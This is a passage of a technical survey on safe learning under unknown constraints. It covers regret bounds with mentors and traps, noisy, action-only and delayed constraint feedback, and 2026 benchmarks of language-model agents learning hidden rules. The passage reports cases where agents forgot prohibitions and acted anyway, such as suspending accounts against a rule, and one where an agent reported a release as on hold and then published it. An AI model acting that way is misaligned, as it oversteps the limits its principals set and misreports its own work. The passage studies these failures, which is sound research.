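Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. The 2025 paper defines regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. Many other definitions of regret would count this agent as successful, because every action available in Hell is equally bad. Sublinear regret is a meaningful safety guarantee under the paper's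 definition, because a single irreversible mistake can add regret proportional to $T$.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. A learner that expects to see the correct action after every round can manage with random questions instead. If it asks in $k$ rounds on average, its regret bound for $k$ rounds grows by a factor of $T/k$.
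2. Adding the distance test turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with irreversible changes. The algorithm itself stays the same.

The third reduction works because the agent never sees its chances of survival, so its guarantee holds for every possible $\mu_t$ at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose $\mu_t$ to describe how the environment moves between states. A "catastrophe" then means, roughly, that the agent ends up in a different state than it would have reached by taking the mentor's action. If the total probability of this is at most $R$, and the agent can lose at most one unit of reward in each later round, it loses at most about $TR$ overall. For one coordinate and a million rounds, that is roughly 32,000 out of a possible million,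 again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Earlier results of this kind covered only a finite number of states. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor, assumed to include the true one. The agent takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. The paper also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action.

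Kosoy measures the length of a run by how far ahead the agent plans. For a planning horizon of a million rounds, and ignoring constants, regret is of order 32,000, but the agent hands over only about 32 decisions to its advisor. The agent needs so few because each of these decisions helps it rule out hypotheses from a finite list. It can also do much better than its advisor, whereas the agents of Plaut and colleagues aim only to match the mentor. But the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses, and listing every plausible environment is unrealistic for most real tasks.

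### The danger of trying everything

An agent without a mentor could pursue a more modest goal, such as eventually acting as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Researchers call an agent asymptotically optimal if it achieves this in every environment a computer program could simulate. This is weaker than sublinear regret against a separate run of the best policy, because the agent may make any number of irreversible mistakes first. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that such agents exist, provided they look only a limited distance ahead.

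Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous. They prove that for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognizable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated. They argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

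The proof first shows that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only nine times, and a second environment is identical except that the tenth try leads to maximal reward forever. Without a tenth try, the agent cannot distinguish the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both. It therefore misses the maximal reward in the second environment and is not asymptotically optimal there.

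Suppose some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time the agent tries it. The agent survives $j$ tries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$, which goes to zero as $j$ grows.

The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent receiving such reward could safely stop exploring. It also sets no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time first. A weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

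An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and another that gives 0 until some unknown round, which may never come, and 1 from then on. If the agent tries the second action in round 100 and gets 0, it should believe with probability 102/103 that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, on a scale where the first action is worth 0.5, so the agent stops trying the second action. It may miss a permanent improvement, but stopping is sensible given what it knows.

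Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Exploration is therefore as safe as the mentor's actions, but Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own and misjudges an unfamiliar situation.

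Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps.

### What asking changes

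These positive results are consistent with the lower bounds for agents that learn a rule only after acting, because an agent that asks a mentor learns the rule before it acts. In the earlier example, where only one of 100 actions is permitted, an agent that learns only by acting may commit 99 violations. If it can ask a mentor who knows the permitted action, it needs one question and commits none. The mentor provides the outside knowledge that other methods get from a safe starting action.

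Someone must therefore know enough about the rule before the agent acts. If nobody knows the rule by then, for example because a regulator has not decided it yet, the mentor is guessing too. The regret guarantee still holds, but it means only that the agent will do almost as well as a mentor who fails. Plaut and colleagues note that the guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero. They argue that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application.

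Long runs make this requirement very demanding. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 99.999% in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million rounds. For a 99% chance, the mentor's risk per round can be no more than about 1 in 100 million. The mentor must also answer before the agent has to act, and keep to one policy throughout. Whether human operators can meet these conditions for AI agents is a separate question.

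Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that providing a human supervisor for every AI system may be impractical. In their model, the agent has no mentor but can abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar.

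An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret in this model, because that round may present an extremely unfamiliar situation. Many standard algorithms have this problem because they begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only in situations close enough to the familiar one, and only where its past observations have not shown that acting is harmful. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, its regret is sublinear, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of coordinates.

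Caution cannot help either if every situation is far from the familiar one. Liaw and Plaut consider a run of $T$ rounds in which every situation lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one. In one world acting always earns 1, and in another it earns $1 - LT$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, a single action earns −999 in the bad world, while never acting forgoes a total of 1,000 in the good one. The agent learns nothing about which world it is in by abstaining, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

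## Rules seen through noisy, partial or late feedback

An agent that has nobody to ask before it acts must rely on feedback afterwards. Penalty and projection methods assume that this feedback is exact and reveals the whole rule after each action. In practice, feedback may be noisy, cover only the chosen action, or arrive many rounds late. Noise is the most harmful of these, because it can make it impossible to achieve both low regret and low hard violation, even if some action satisfies the rule in every round.

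### Two worlds that look the same

Aggarwal proves this incompatibility for the spending agent, which chooses an amount $x_t$ between 0 and 1 and has loss $-x_t$. Let $\theta$ be between 0 and 1/2. The agent does not know which of two worlds it is in.

- In World A the limit is always 1/2, but each report of the constraint value $x_t - 1/2$ is wrong by $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, with equal probability.
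- In World B the reports are exact, but the limit itself is $1/2-\theta$ or $1/2+\theta$ in each round, with equal probability.

Let $\theta = 0.3$. In World A the limit is 0.5, but the reports make it look like 0.2 or 0.8. In World B the limit really is 0.2 or 0.8. In either world, an agent that spends 0.4 sees a value of $+0.2$ or $-0.4$, each half the time. Since the observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the agent's actions, whatever algorithm it uses. But the best permitted action is to spend 0.5 in World A and only 0.2 in World B if the rule must hold in every round.

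The proof looks at one round at a time. Write $y = x - 1/2$. In World A, the agent's regret against spending 1/2 is $-y$. In World B, its violation is $[y+\theta]_+$ if the limit is low and $[y-\theta]_+$ if it is high, so the expected violation is half the sum of the two. Regret in A plus twice the expected violation in B is therefore

$$-y + [y+\theta]_+ + [y-\theta]_+.$$

If $y$ is below $-\theta$, both positive parts are zero and the total is $-y$, which is more than $\theta$. If $y$ lies between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, only the first positive part counts and the total is exactly $\theta$. If $y$ is above $\theta$, the total is $-y + 2y = y$, again more than $\theta$. Adding up over $T$ rounds gives

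$$\mathbb{E}_A[\text{Regret}_T] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_B[\text{Hard violation}] \ge \theta T.$$

If both quantities were below $\theta T/3$, the left side would be below $\theta T$, so the larger one is at least $\theta T/3$. For $\theta = 0.3$ and $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, this bound is 100. The table shows agents that spend the same amount in every round.

| Spending per round | Regret in World A | Expected hard violation in World B | Regret plus twice the violation |
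|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.8 | −300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | −500 | 500 | 500 |

An agent that always spends 0.4 meets the bound exactly, so this pair of worlds cannot give a stronger bound. A longer run does not help the agent, because further reports have the same distribution in both worlds. A second, independent reading of the same round's rule would help, since the two readings would sometimes disagree in World A but never in World B.

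World B does not need to be random. For any given learner, at least one fixed sequence of limits produces a violation at least as high as the average over all sequences, so an adversary could choose that sequence in advance.

The conflict depends on judging each action by the limit that applied in that round. If the rule only had to hold on average, spending 0.5 would be right in both worlds. Stradi and colleagues compute hard violation from the average rule, so an agent that spends 0.5 in World B would have zero hard violation.

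### When the learner knows how the reports err

The argument above requires the learner to be somewhat uncertain about the measuring process, because the reports contain errors in World A and none in World B. Suppose instead that the learner knows the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any extra variation in the reports must then come from the rule, and a learner with enough reports can detect it.

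Detecting it is slow, however. If the limit moves up or down from 1/2 by $s$ at random instead of staying fixed there, the variance of the reports rises from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + s^2$. An estimate of the variance from $T$ reports has an error of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt{T}$, so the learner cannot reliably notice the movement if $s$ is smaller than about $\sigma T^{-1/4}$. By much the same reasoning as before, a movement of this size forces either regret or hard violation of order $T^{3/4}$.

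Aggarwal gets a stronger bound by letting the limit move in both worlds. The two distributions of movements have the same mean, the same variance and the same averages of higher powers up to some order, but different largest values. An action satisfies the rule in every round only if it satisfies it after the largest movement, and normal noise blurs exactly this feature. If the averages agree for the first $2\nu-1$ powers, the bound is of order $T^{1-1/(4\nu)}$. The exponent is 3/4 for $\nu = 1$, 7/8 for $\nu = 2$ and 11/12 for $\nu = 3$. Letting $\nu$ grow slowly with $T$ gives a bound of order

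$$T\left(\frac{\log\log T}{\log T}\right)^2.$$

This is nearly linear because the factor multiplying $T$ shrinks slowly. It falls from 0.078 at a thousand rounds to 0.014 at a trillion, while $1/\sqrt{T}$ falls by a factor of more than 30,000. Therefore, no algorithm can keep both regret and hard violation at order $T^{0.99}$, or at any other fixed power of $T$ below 1. The theorem does not rule out barely sublinear rates such as $T/\log T$.

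The constants are small, so for $\sigma = 1$ the theorem guarantees only that either regret or hard violation reaches about 220 over a million rounds, and about 15,000 over 100 million. But the bound grows 68-fold when the run is 100 times as long, while $\sqrt{T}$ grows only tenfold.

The result also relies on unbounded noise. If the learner knew that errors never exceed 0.1, a single report 0.3 above the value for a limit of 1/2 would prove that the limit had moved by at least 0.2. The learner could then infer the largest movement from the range of the reports. Aggarwal therefore does not extend the theorem to bounded errors with a known distribution.

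### Keeping to a budget despite the noise

Suppose an agent spends exactly the limit in every round, and the reports have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 0.1. The positive part of a report averages about 0.04. A learner that added up the positive parts would record a violation of about 40,000 over a million rounds, although there was none. If it added up the signed reports, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would typically be around 100 above or below zero. Budget violation depends only on signed sums, so a learner can control it even when the reports are noisy.

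Aggarwal's algorithm for this, called LEDGER, keeps a running balance $Q_t$ of reported overspending and uses an exponential penalty. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner computes the penalty weight $w_t = \alpha(e^{\alpha Q_{t-1}} - 1)$ from the previous balance, where $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.
2. It acts, and receives one noisy reading each of the slope of the loss, the slope of the constraint and the value of the constraint.
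3. It takes a gradient step on the loss plus $w_t$ times the constraint, then moves to the nearest available action.
4. It cuts the reported value off at $\pm 1/\alpha$, adds it to the balance and subtracts a small correction. If the balance is now negative, it resets it to zero.

The learner sets the weight before the reports arrive, so the weight is uncorrelated with the new error in the slope, even if the errors in the three readings are related to each other. The cutoff stops one extreme reading from inflating the exponential, so the errors need only have limited variance. The reset prevents slack in early rounds from offsetting later violations. Resets have little effect on the proof because the weight is zero when the balance is zero. The correction, adapted from the method of Yu and colleagues, offsets the extra regret from large penalty weights.

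The proof shows that expected regret plus the expected value of $e^{\alpha Q_T} - \alpha Q_T - 1$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. The second term is never negative, so expected regret is also at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. Regret cannot be lower than about $-T$, so the expected exponential is at most of order $T$ and the expected balance $Q_T$ is at most of order $(\log T)/\alpha$. The corrections keep some overspending out of the balance, which adds terms of order $\alpha T$ and $\sqrt{T\log T}$ to the bound on the budget violation. The sum of $(\log T)/\alpha$ and $\alpha T$ is smallest when $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, and the expected violation is then at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

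LEDGER needs common feasibility but no margin, and its guarantee holds even against an adversary that sees each action before choosing the rule. A learner that does not know $T$ can keep both rates by restarting the algorithm on stretches that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on). The constants are again large. With slopes of at most 1, actions at most 1 apart, exact slopes and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bounds over a million rounds are about 4,400 for regret and 108,000 (0.11 per round) for budget violation.

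### Why the logarithm is necessary

Aggarwal also proves that a learner with noisy reports cannot reduce budget violation to order $\sqrt{T}$ while keeping sublinear regret. The proof uses two fixed rules, again with loss $-x$. The permissive rule has constraint $\rho(x-1)$, which allows every action from 0 to 1, so the best action is 1. The strict rule has constraint $\rho x$, which allows only 0. The two constraints have the same slope and differ by $\rho$ everywhere, so the learner can tell them apart only from the noisy values.

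Telling the two rules apart takes about $\sigma^2/\rho^2$ readings. But a learner that wrongly settles on the strict rule may have regret close to $T$. To keep regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, it must hold the chance of this mistake to about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which multiplies the number of readings needed by a factor of order $\log T$. While gathering them, it has to keep playing close to 1, which violates the strict rule by about $\rho$ per round if that rule is the true one. If $\rho$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{\log T/T}$, the readings take up the whole run and the total violation is about $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$.

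The precise result is that a learner which guarantees an expected budget violation of at most $B$, for $B$ up to $T/2$, has worst-case regret of at least

$$\frac{T}{4}\exp\left(-\frac{4B^2}{\sigma^2 T}\right).$$

The table gives this bound for $\sigma = 1$ and a million rounds.

| Guaranteed budget violation | Worst-case regret is at least |
|---|---|
| 250 | 194,700 |
| 500 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,580 |
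| 1,500 | 31 |

Guaranteeing a budget violation of at most $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 here, forces regret of at least 0.46% of $T$, however long the run is. The logarithm makes less difference at this run length than one might expect from the theory, since the bound allows regret of 1,000 once the budget violation reaches about 1,175. The same bounds hold for terminal violation, because no action builds up slack under the strict rule.

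### How some learners avoid every violation despite noise

The pessimistic methods of Usmanova, Hutchinson and their colleagues also work from noisy feedback about the rule, yet with high probability they never break it. They assume that the rule is fixed and that the learner starts with a known action that satisfies it with some slack. Aggarwal's two constructions show why they need both assumptions.

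In World B with $\theta = 0.3$, spending nothing always leaves slack of at least 0.2. Even if the agent knows this, it cannot avoid the conflict, because the limit may be moving. If it knew that the limit was fixed, it could rule out World B and average the reports. After 1,000 rounds, its estimate of the limit would then have a standard error of about 0.01.

In the budget example the rule is fixed, but under the strict rule the only permitted action lies exactly on the limit. Knowing that 0 is permitted does not solve the problem, because each round the learner uses to take readings at 0 adds 1 to its regret if the rule is permissive.

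### Seeing only the chosen action's value

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) illustrates action-only feedback with the tuning of a machine-learning model whose predictions must be fast. Each trial shows the error and speed of only the configuration tried.

If the actions are separate options, the usual remedy is to divide the observed value by the probability of the chosen action and count every other action as zero. If an action has a constraint value of 0.5 and the learner takes it 1% of the time, the estimate is 50 when the learner takes it and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. But the estimates become extremely variable as probabilities approach zero, and ordinary gradient methods lose their regret bounds. Si Salem therefore uses mirror descent, a family of methods whose steps can be better suited to probabilities.

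Si Salem's algorithm keeps the expected total of the constraint values at order $\sqrt{T}$. Regret is also of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the comparator's total movement is bounded and the learner knows a measure of this movement. If the movement is bounded but the learner does not know this measure, the regret bound rises to order $T^{2/3}$. Larger movements can raise both bounds. Unlike the guarantee for the exponential penalty under exact feedback, this guarantee requires a margin and lets slack in some rounds offset violations in others.

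Hiding the rules can weaken the guarantees much more than hiding the losses. If the rules depart from a fixed distribution by a total of $C$, the regret bound of Stradi and colleagues stays at order $\sqrt{T} + C$ when the learner sees the whole rule but only the loss of the action it chose. When it also sees the constraint value of only that action, the bounds depend on how many times it tries each action at the start. With $T^\beta$ trials per action and $\beta$ at least 1/2, the regret bound is of order $T^\beta + C\,T^{1-\beta}$ and the hard violation bound is of order $T^\beta + C$.

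Over a million rounds with $C = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, setting $\beta = 1/2$ bounds violation at about 2,000 but gives no useful bound on regret. Increasing $\beta$ to 3/4 lowers the regret bound to about 63,000 and raises the violation bound to about 33,000. With exact feedback, both bounds would be about 2,000. The guarantee without exact feedback also requires a single action with slack in every round, whereas a mixture of actions is enough with exact feedback.

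If actions form a continuous range, the learner can estimate slopes by randomly nudging its action. With one coordinate, it plans an action $y$ but plays $y+\delta$ or $y-\delta$ with equal probability. It then divides the observed value by $\delta$, and changes the sign if it moved down. The average of the two possible estimates is

$$\frac{g(y+\delta) - g(y-\delta)}{2\delta},$$

which is close to the slope of $g$ at $y$. Small nudges make this average accurate but individual estimates very noisy. Wang, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Projection-Free Online Learning with Time-Varying Constraints*, use nudges of order $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 over a million rounds, so an estimate can be about 30 times as large as the value behind it.

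The method of Wang and colleagues has expected regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and hard violation of order $T^{3/4}\log T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each is about 31,600 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the exponential penalty with exact feedback. The missing information does not explain the whole difference, because the method also replaces projection with a step that needs less computation, and its rates are the same when it has full information about the functions.

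Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* that action-only feedback requires a new way of combining losses and constraints, and that previous work overlooked this. This is a reason for caution about earlier bounds of this kind. One possible difficulty is that the penalty weight in Wang and colleagues' method already includes the newest violation, so it varies with the same random nudge used to estimate the slope. The usual argument for such estimates treats the weight as fixed.

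Guarantees can be weaker still when several agents share a problem and each sees only part of it. *One-Point Sampling for Distributed Bandit Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) obtains regret of order $T^{3/4+a}$ and violation of order $T^{1-a/2}$, where $a$ is a tuning parameter between 0 and 1/4. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 126,000 and 501,000 for $a = 0.1$ and a million rounds, which allows an average violation of about half a unit per round.

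### Rules disclosed late

Suppose the spending limit is always 1/2 but the agent sees each result $m$ rounds late. If it spends 1 each round until it sees a result, it overspends by 0.5 in each of the first $m+1$ rounds. With a delay of 99 rounds, the total overspend is 50, compared with 0.5 when there is no delay.

The general guarantees worsen faster than this. *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studies adversarial losses and rules that both arrive $m$ rounds late. Its algorithm uses an exponential penalty, but computes each weight only from violations already revealed when the learner acted. Regret against a fixed action that satisfies every rule is of order $(m+1)^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, and hard violation is of order $(m+1)^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\log T$. The result needs no margin, but it assumes that the adversary fixes all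 the functions in advance.

Delay adds less regret when there are only losses. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) covers delays that vary from round to round, where the extra regret is of order the square root of the total delay. For a constant delay of $m$ rounds, this is about $\sqrt{mT}$. The table compares the two cases for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

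| Delay $m$ | Factor $(m+1)^{3/2}$ | Regret with late losses and rules | Extra regret with late losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 31.6 | 31,600 | 3,000 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,950 |

With a delay of 99 rounds, the guarantee for late rules is therefore empty over a million rounds. Part of the gap comes from the method. Abdullah and colleagues explain that for losses alone, a simpler choice of step sizes would make the bound grow only in proportion to $m+1$. That choice requires a known limit on the slopes, which is hard to provide when the penalty weights grow during the run.

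They accept the larger factor because their algorithm can then benefit from predictions of the missing feedback. The $\sqrt{T}$ in their bounds is a worst case, and the actual term depends on how wrong the predictions are. With perfect predictions, regret stays below a constant and hard violation falls to order $(m+1)\log T$. If the comparator may change over time and the learner does not know by how much, the worst-case violation rises to order $T^{3/4}$ for a fixed delay, even if some fixed action satisfies every rule.

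The same bounds cover rules that depend on several recent actions, such as a cap on spending over any seven days. The full effect of today's spending is clear only six days later, so Abdullah and colleagues treat this as a delayed-feedback problem. With daily decisions, $m$ is 6 for this cap and the factor $(m+1)^{3/2}$ is about 18.5.

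## Experiments with language-model agents that learn rules by breaking them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. In 2026, several groups tested such agents on tasks with rules that the agents had to discover. An agent can fail by breaking a rule before anything has revealed it. This may be unavoidable, just as a learner facing $N$ untried actions may have to try nearly all of them. The agent can also fail by breaking the rule again after it has been revealed, which is avoidable as long as some permitted action exists.

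*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines a workplace version of the first failure. The user has asked for the action, but the facts that make it a violation are not in the agent's context (the text the model can read when it acts). The definition excludes cases where the model ignores information in its context.

### Constraints disclosed only when a plan breaks them

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated violations separately. It uses 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, with an average of about 41 hidden constraints per task in the main experiment. Roughly half of the constraints concern the world (there is no iron at home) and the rest concern the user (the user worries about tools that produce high heat).

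The agent proposes a plan, and other language models check it against the constraints. The agent then learns, in plain words, which constraints the plan broke, and tries again. A run ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent reaches the turn limit, or when two plans in a row break only constraints already disclosed. A run counts as accurate only if the final plan also scores well for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

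The table shows six of the ten models, and its last column adds repeated violations of world and user constraints.

| Model | Accuracy | Runs ending in a plan that breaks no constraint | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 89.6% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.9% | 85.3% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.4% | 67.8% | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.5% | 77.0% | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.5% | 91.2% | 0.38 |
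| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 82.4% | 0.86 |

First violations are far more common than repeats. GPT-5 triggered about 4.5 constraints per turn over an average of 6.2 turns, or very roughly 28 per task. More accurate models tended to trigger more constraints per turn, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models propose more varied plans after a rejection. Counting all violations would therefore make the most successful agents look the worst.

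The ten models averaged 0.295 repeated violations of world constraints and 0.503 of user constraints per task. About 18% of runs stopped early because the agent was stuck, having produced two plans in a row that broke only constraints already disclosed to it. Each of these runs contains at least two repeats, so they account for at least 45% of all repeated violations.

These violations were harmless because nobody carried out the plans. The feedback was unusually informative, since it stated each broken constraint in full. The tasks were all text-based household problems, language models did the judging, and the constraints were simpler than most real preferences.

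### Why agents break rules they already know

Forgetting explains some of the repeated violations. When Liu and colleagues gave four models a list of all disclosed constraints at every turn, the share of runs ending in a valid plan typically rose by 5% to 15%. Accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four, so the list did little to help those models find a good plan within the constraints.

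In another test, agents often addressed new criticism by breaking a constraint they had previously satisfied. Their initial plans satisfied every constraint but were otherwise poor, and they revised the plans after receiving feedback on the weaknesses. Accuracy rose by about 10%, but the share of valid plans fell by about 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones.

Agents are more likely to forget rules in long sessions, especially prohibitions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), agents receive eight arbitrary style rules at the start of a session. As the session goes on, they stop following rules against doing something but keep following rules that require them to add something. Someone who checks only the required additions could therefore miss that the agents no longer follow the prohibitions.

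Many agents also summarize their history when it gets too long to keep in full. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) documents cases where the summary keeps the goal but omits a prohibition. In one test, two models received the same faulty summary of a content-moderation task, and both drafted a recommendation to suspend five linked accounts. One then asked the policy lead for approval, while the other suspended the accounts, which the omitted rule had forbidden. In another case, an agent reported that a software release was on hold, then published it on the next turn.

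The agents in these last two studies were told the rules at the outset. The results still matter for agents that learn rules by breaking them, because a lesson is useful only while it stays in the agent's context.

### Inferring a norm from a sanction

A sanction often shows that an action was wrong without stating the rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out the rule from such signals. A newcomer enters a grid that simulates a place such as a café, where five to nine other agents are already present. It has two goals, for example to order at the counter and then leave. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, such as a ban on entering a marked zone or a requirement to queue in a zigzag. The newcomer can break the norm, but is then marked with a red X for one step. It also sees every X that the other agents receive.

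The newcomer has 200 steps to learn and writes down its current belief about the norm at each step. It then has to act on its final belief in new episodes, where the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Agent, in the layout where it learned | Joint success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
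| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol can usually follow a norm it has been told, so the main difficulty is finding the norm. What the agents learned carried over fairly well to new layouts, where Claude Opus 5 still reached 51.3%. The best human attempts reached 88%, but this figure uses only the best result for each of 25 norms, which were attempted four times on average, so it mainly shows that the tasks are solvable.

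The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then changed little, although the agents kept breaking the norm and seeing the sanction. These later violations are hard to classify because they repeat earlier violations of the same norm, but the agents have never seen that norm stated.

Agents' beliefs about the rules improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and dropped it only after it was next sanctioned itself. An agent that learns this way has to commit violations to get information it could have gotten by watching others.

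Training helped only a little. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes), but the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. Larger models might benefit more from such training.

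NormGym also makes learning easier than it would be in most real communities. The norms never change, every violation brings an immediate and visible sanction, and the other agents follow scripts.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent discusses exam questions with two other agents, which share their reasoning only if its messages follow a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the sanction is that they reply "No response." Newcomers that only kept a record of the last ten discussions largely failed to learn the norm. Adding a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the norm helped, but the results varied widely with the norm and the model behind the component.

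The agents also copied habits that had nothing to do with the norm. If another agent always used a certain symbol, the newcomer tended to use it too, and the agents that followed the norm best did this most. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used many words, such as opening with a sonnet. For the strongest model, both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell by more than half.

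Li, Zhang and colleagues found less confusion when they added an irrelevant habit to their simulated community. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, they tested only norms that the model had already solved perfectly, so the test provides little evidence about harder cases.

### Reasoning about hidden rules during the task

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, use a separate model to work out the rules. Their five text environments include a simulated household where an agent cannot hold two objects at once. An agent that tries sees only "Nothing happened" and often tries again.

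One model, the actor, takes the actions. After every six steps, a second model, the thinker, reads the whole history. It summarizes progress, proposes a hidden rule that would explain recent failures, and writes a new plan, which the actor then sees. During training, the thinker received a reward if the actor's score improved after its advice.

With the trained thinker, the average score rose from 27.8 to 46.7 when LLaMA3-8B was the actor and from 40.9 to 54.3 when Qwen2.5-7B was. The gains, which the abstract gives as 14 to 19 points, were uneven across environments.

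| Environment | LLaMA3-8B alone | With thinker | Qwen2.5-7B alone | With thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfworld (used in training) | 32.2 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Sciworld (used in training) | 20.3 | 55.4 | 39.8 | 72.7 |
| BabyAI | 42.4 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 63.1 |
| Jericho | 14.2 | 26.3 | 9.0 | 19.9 |
| PDDL | 29.9 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 20.9 |

LLaMA3-8B gained an average of about 33 points in the two environments used to train the thinker and about 9 in the other three. The thinker made Qwen2.5-7B perform worse on PDDL, a set of planning problems.

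The thinker made runs take 1.4 times as long. Running each task five times and keeping the best attempt took five times as long but scored higher, 66.3 against 55.5 in that comparison. An agent can do this only if it can start over, which is impossible when a violation has lasting effects.

The hidden rules here are limits on what is possible, so breaking one only wastes a step. Chen and colleagues measure task scores and repeated actions, not repeated violations. Their actors are small, older models, and the gains may not carry over to current ones.

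*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 20 text games with deliberately odd rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each agent plays a game five or ten times and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. On a scale normalized across games, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and gained 23.0 points between its early and late attempts. GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 and gained 23.8, while GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 and gained 9.2. Current models can learn hidden rules from feedback, although these are rules for winning a game and not prohibitions.

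How agents store experience also affects how much they improve. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past attempts produced a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 14.8 for writing down lessons and 1.8 for rewriting the agent's instructions. The ranking was different with Claude Opus 5, so full records are not always best. But written lessons can be wrong. In a game about combining ingredients, one agent responded to a single failure with a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

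### Testing a constraint before adopting it

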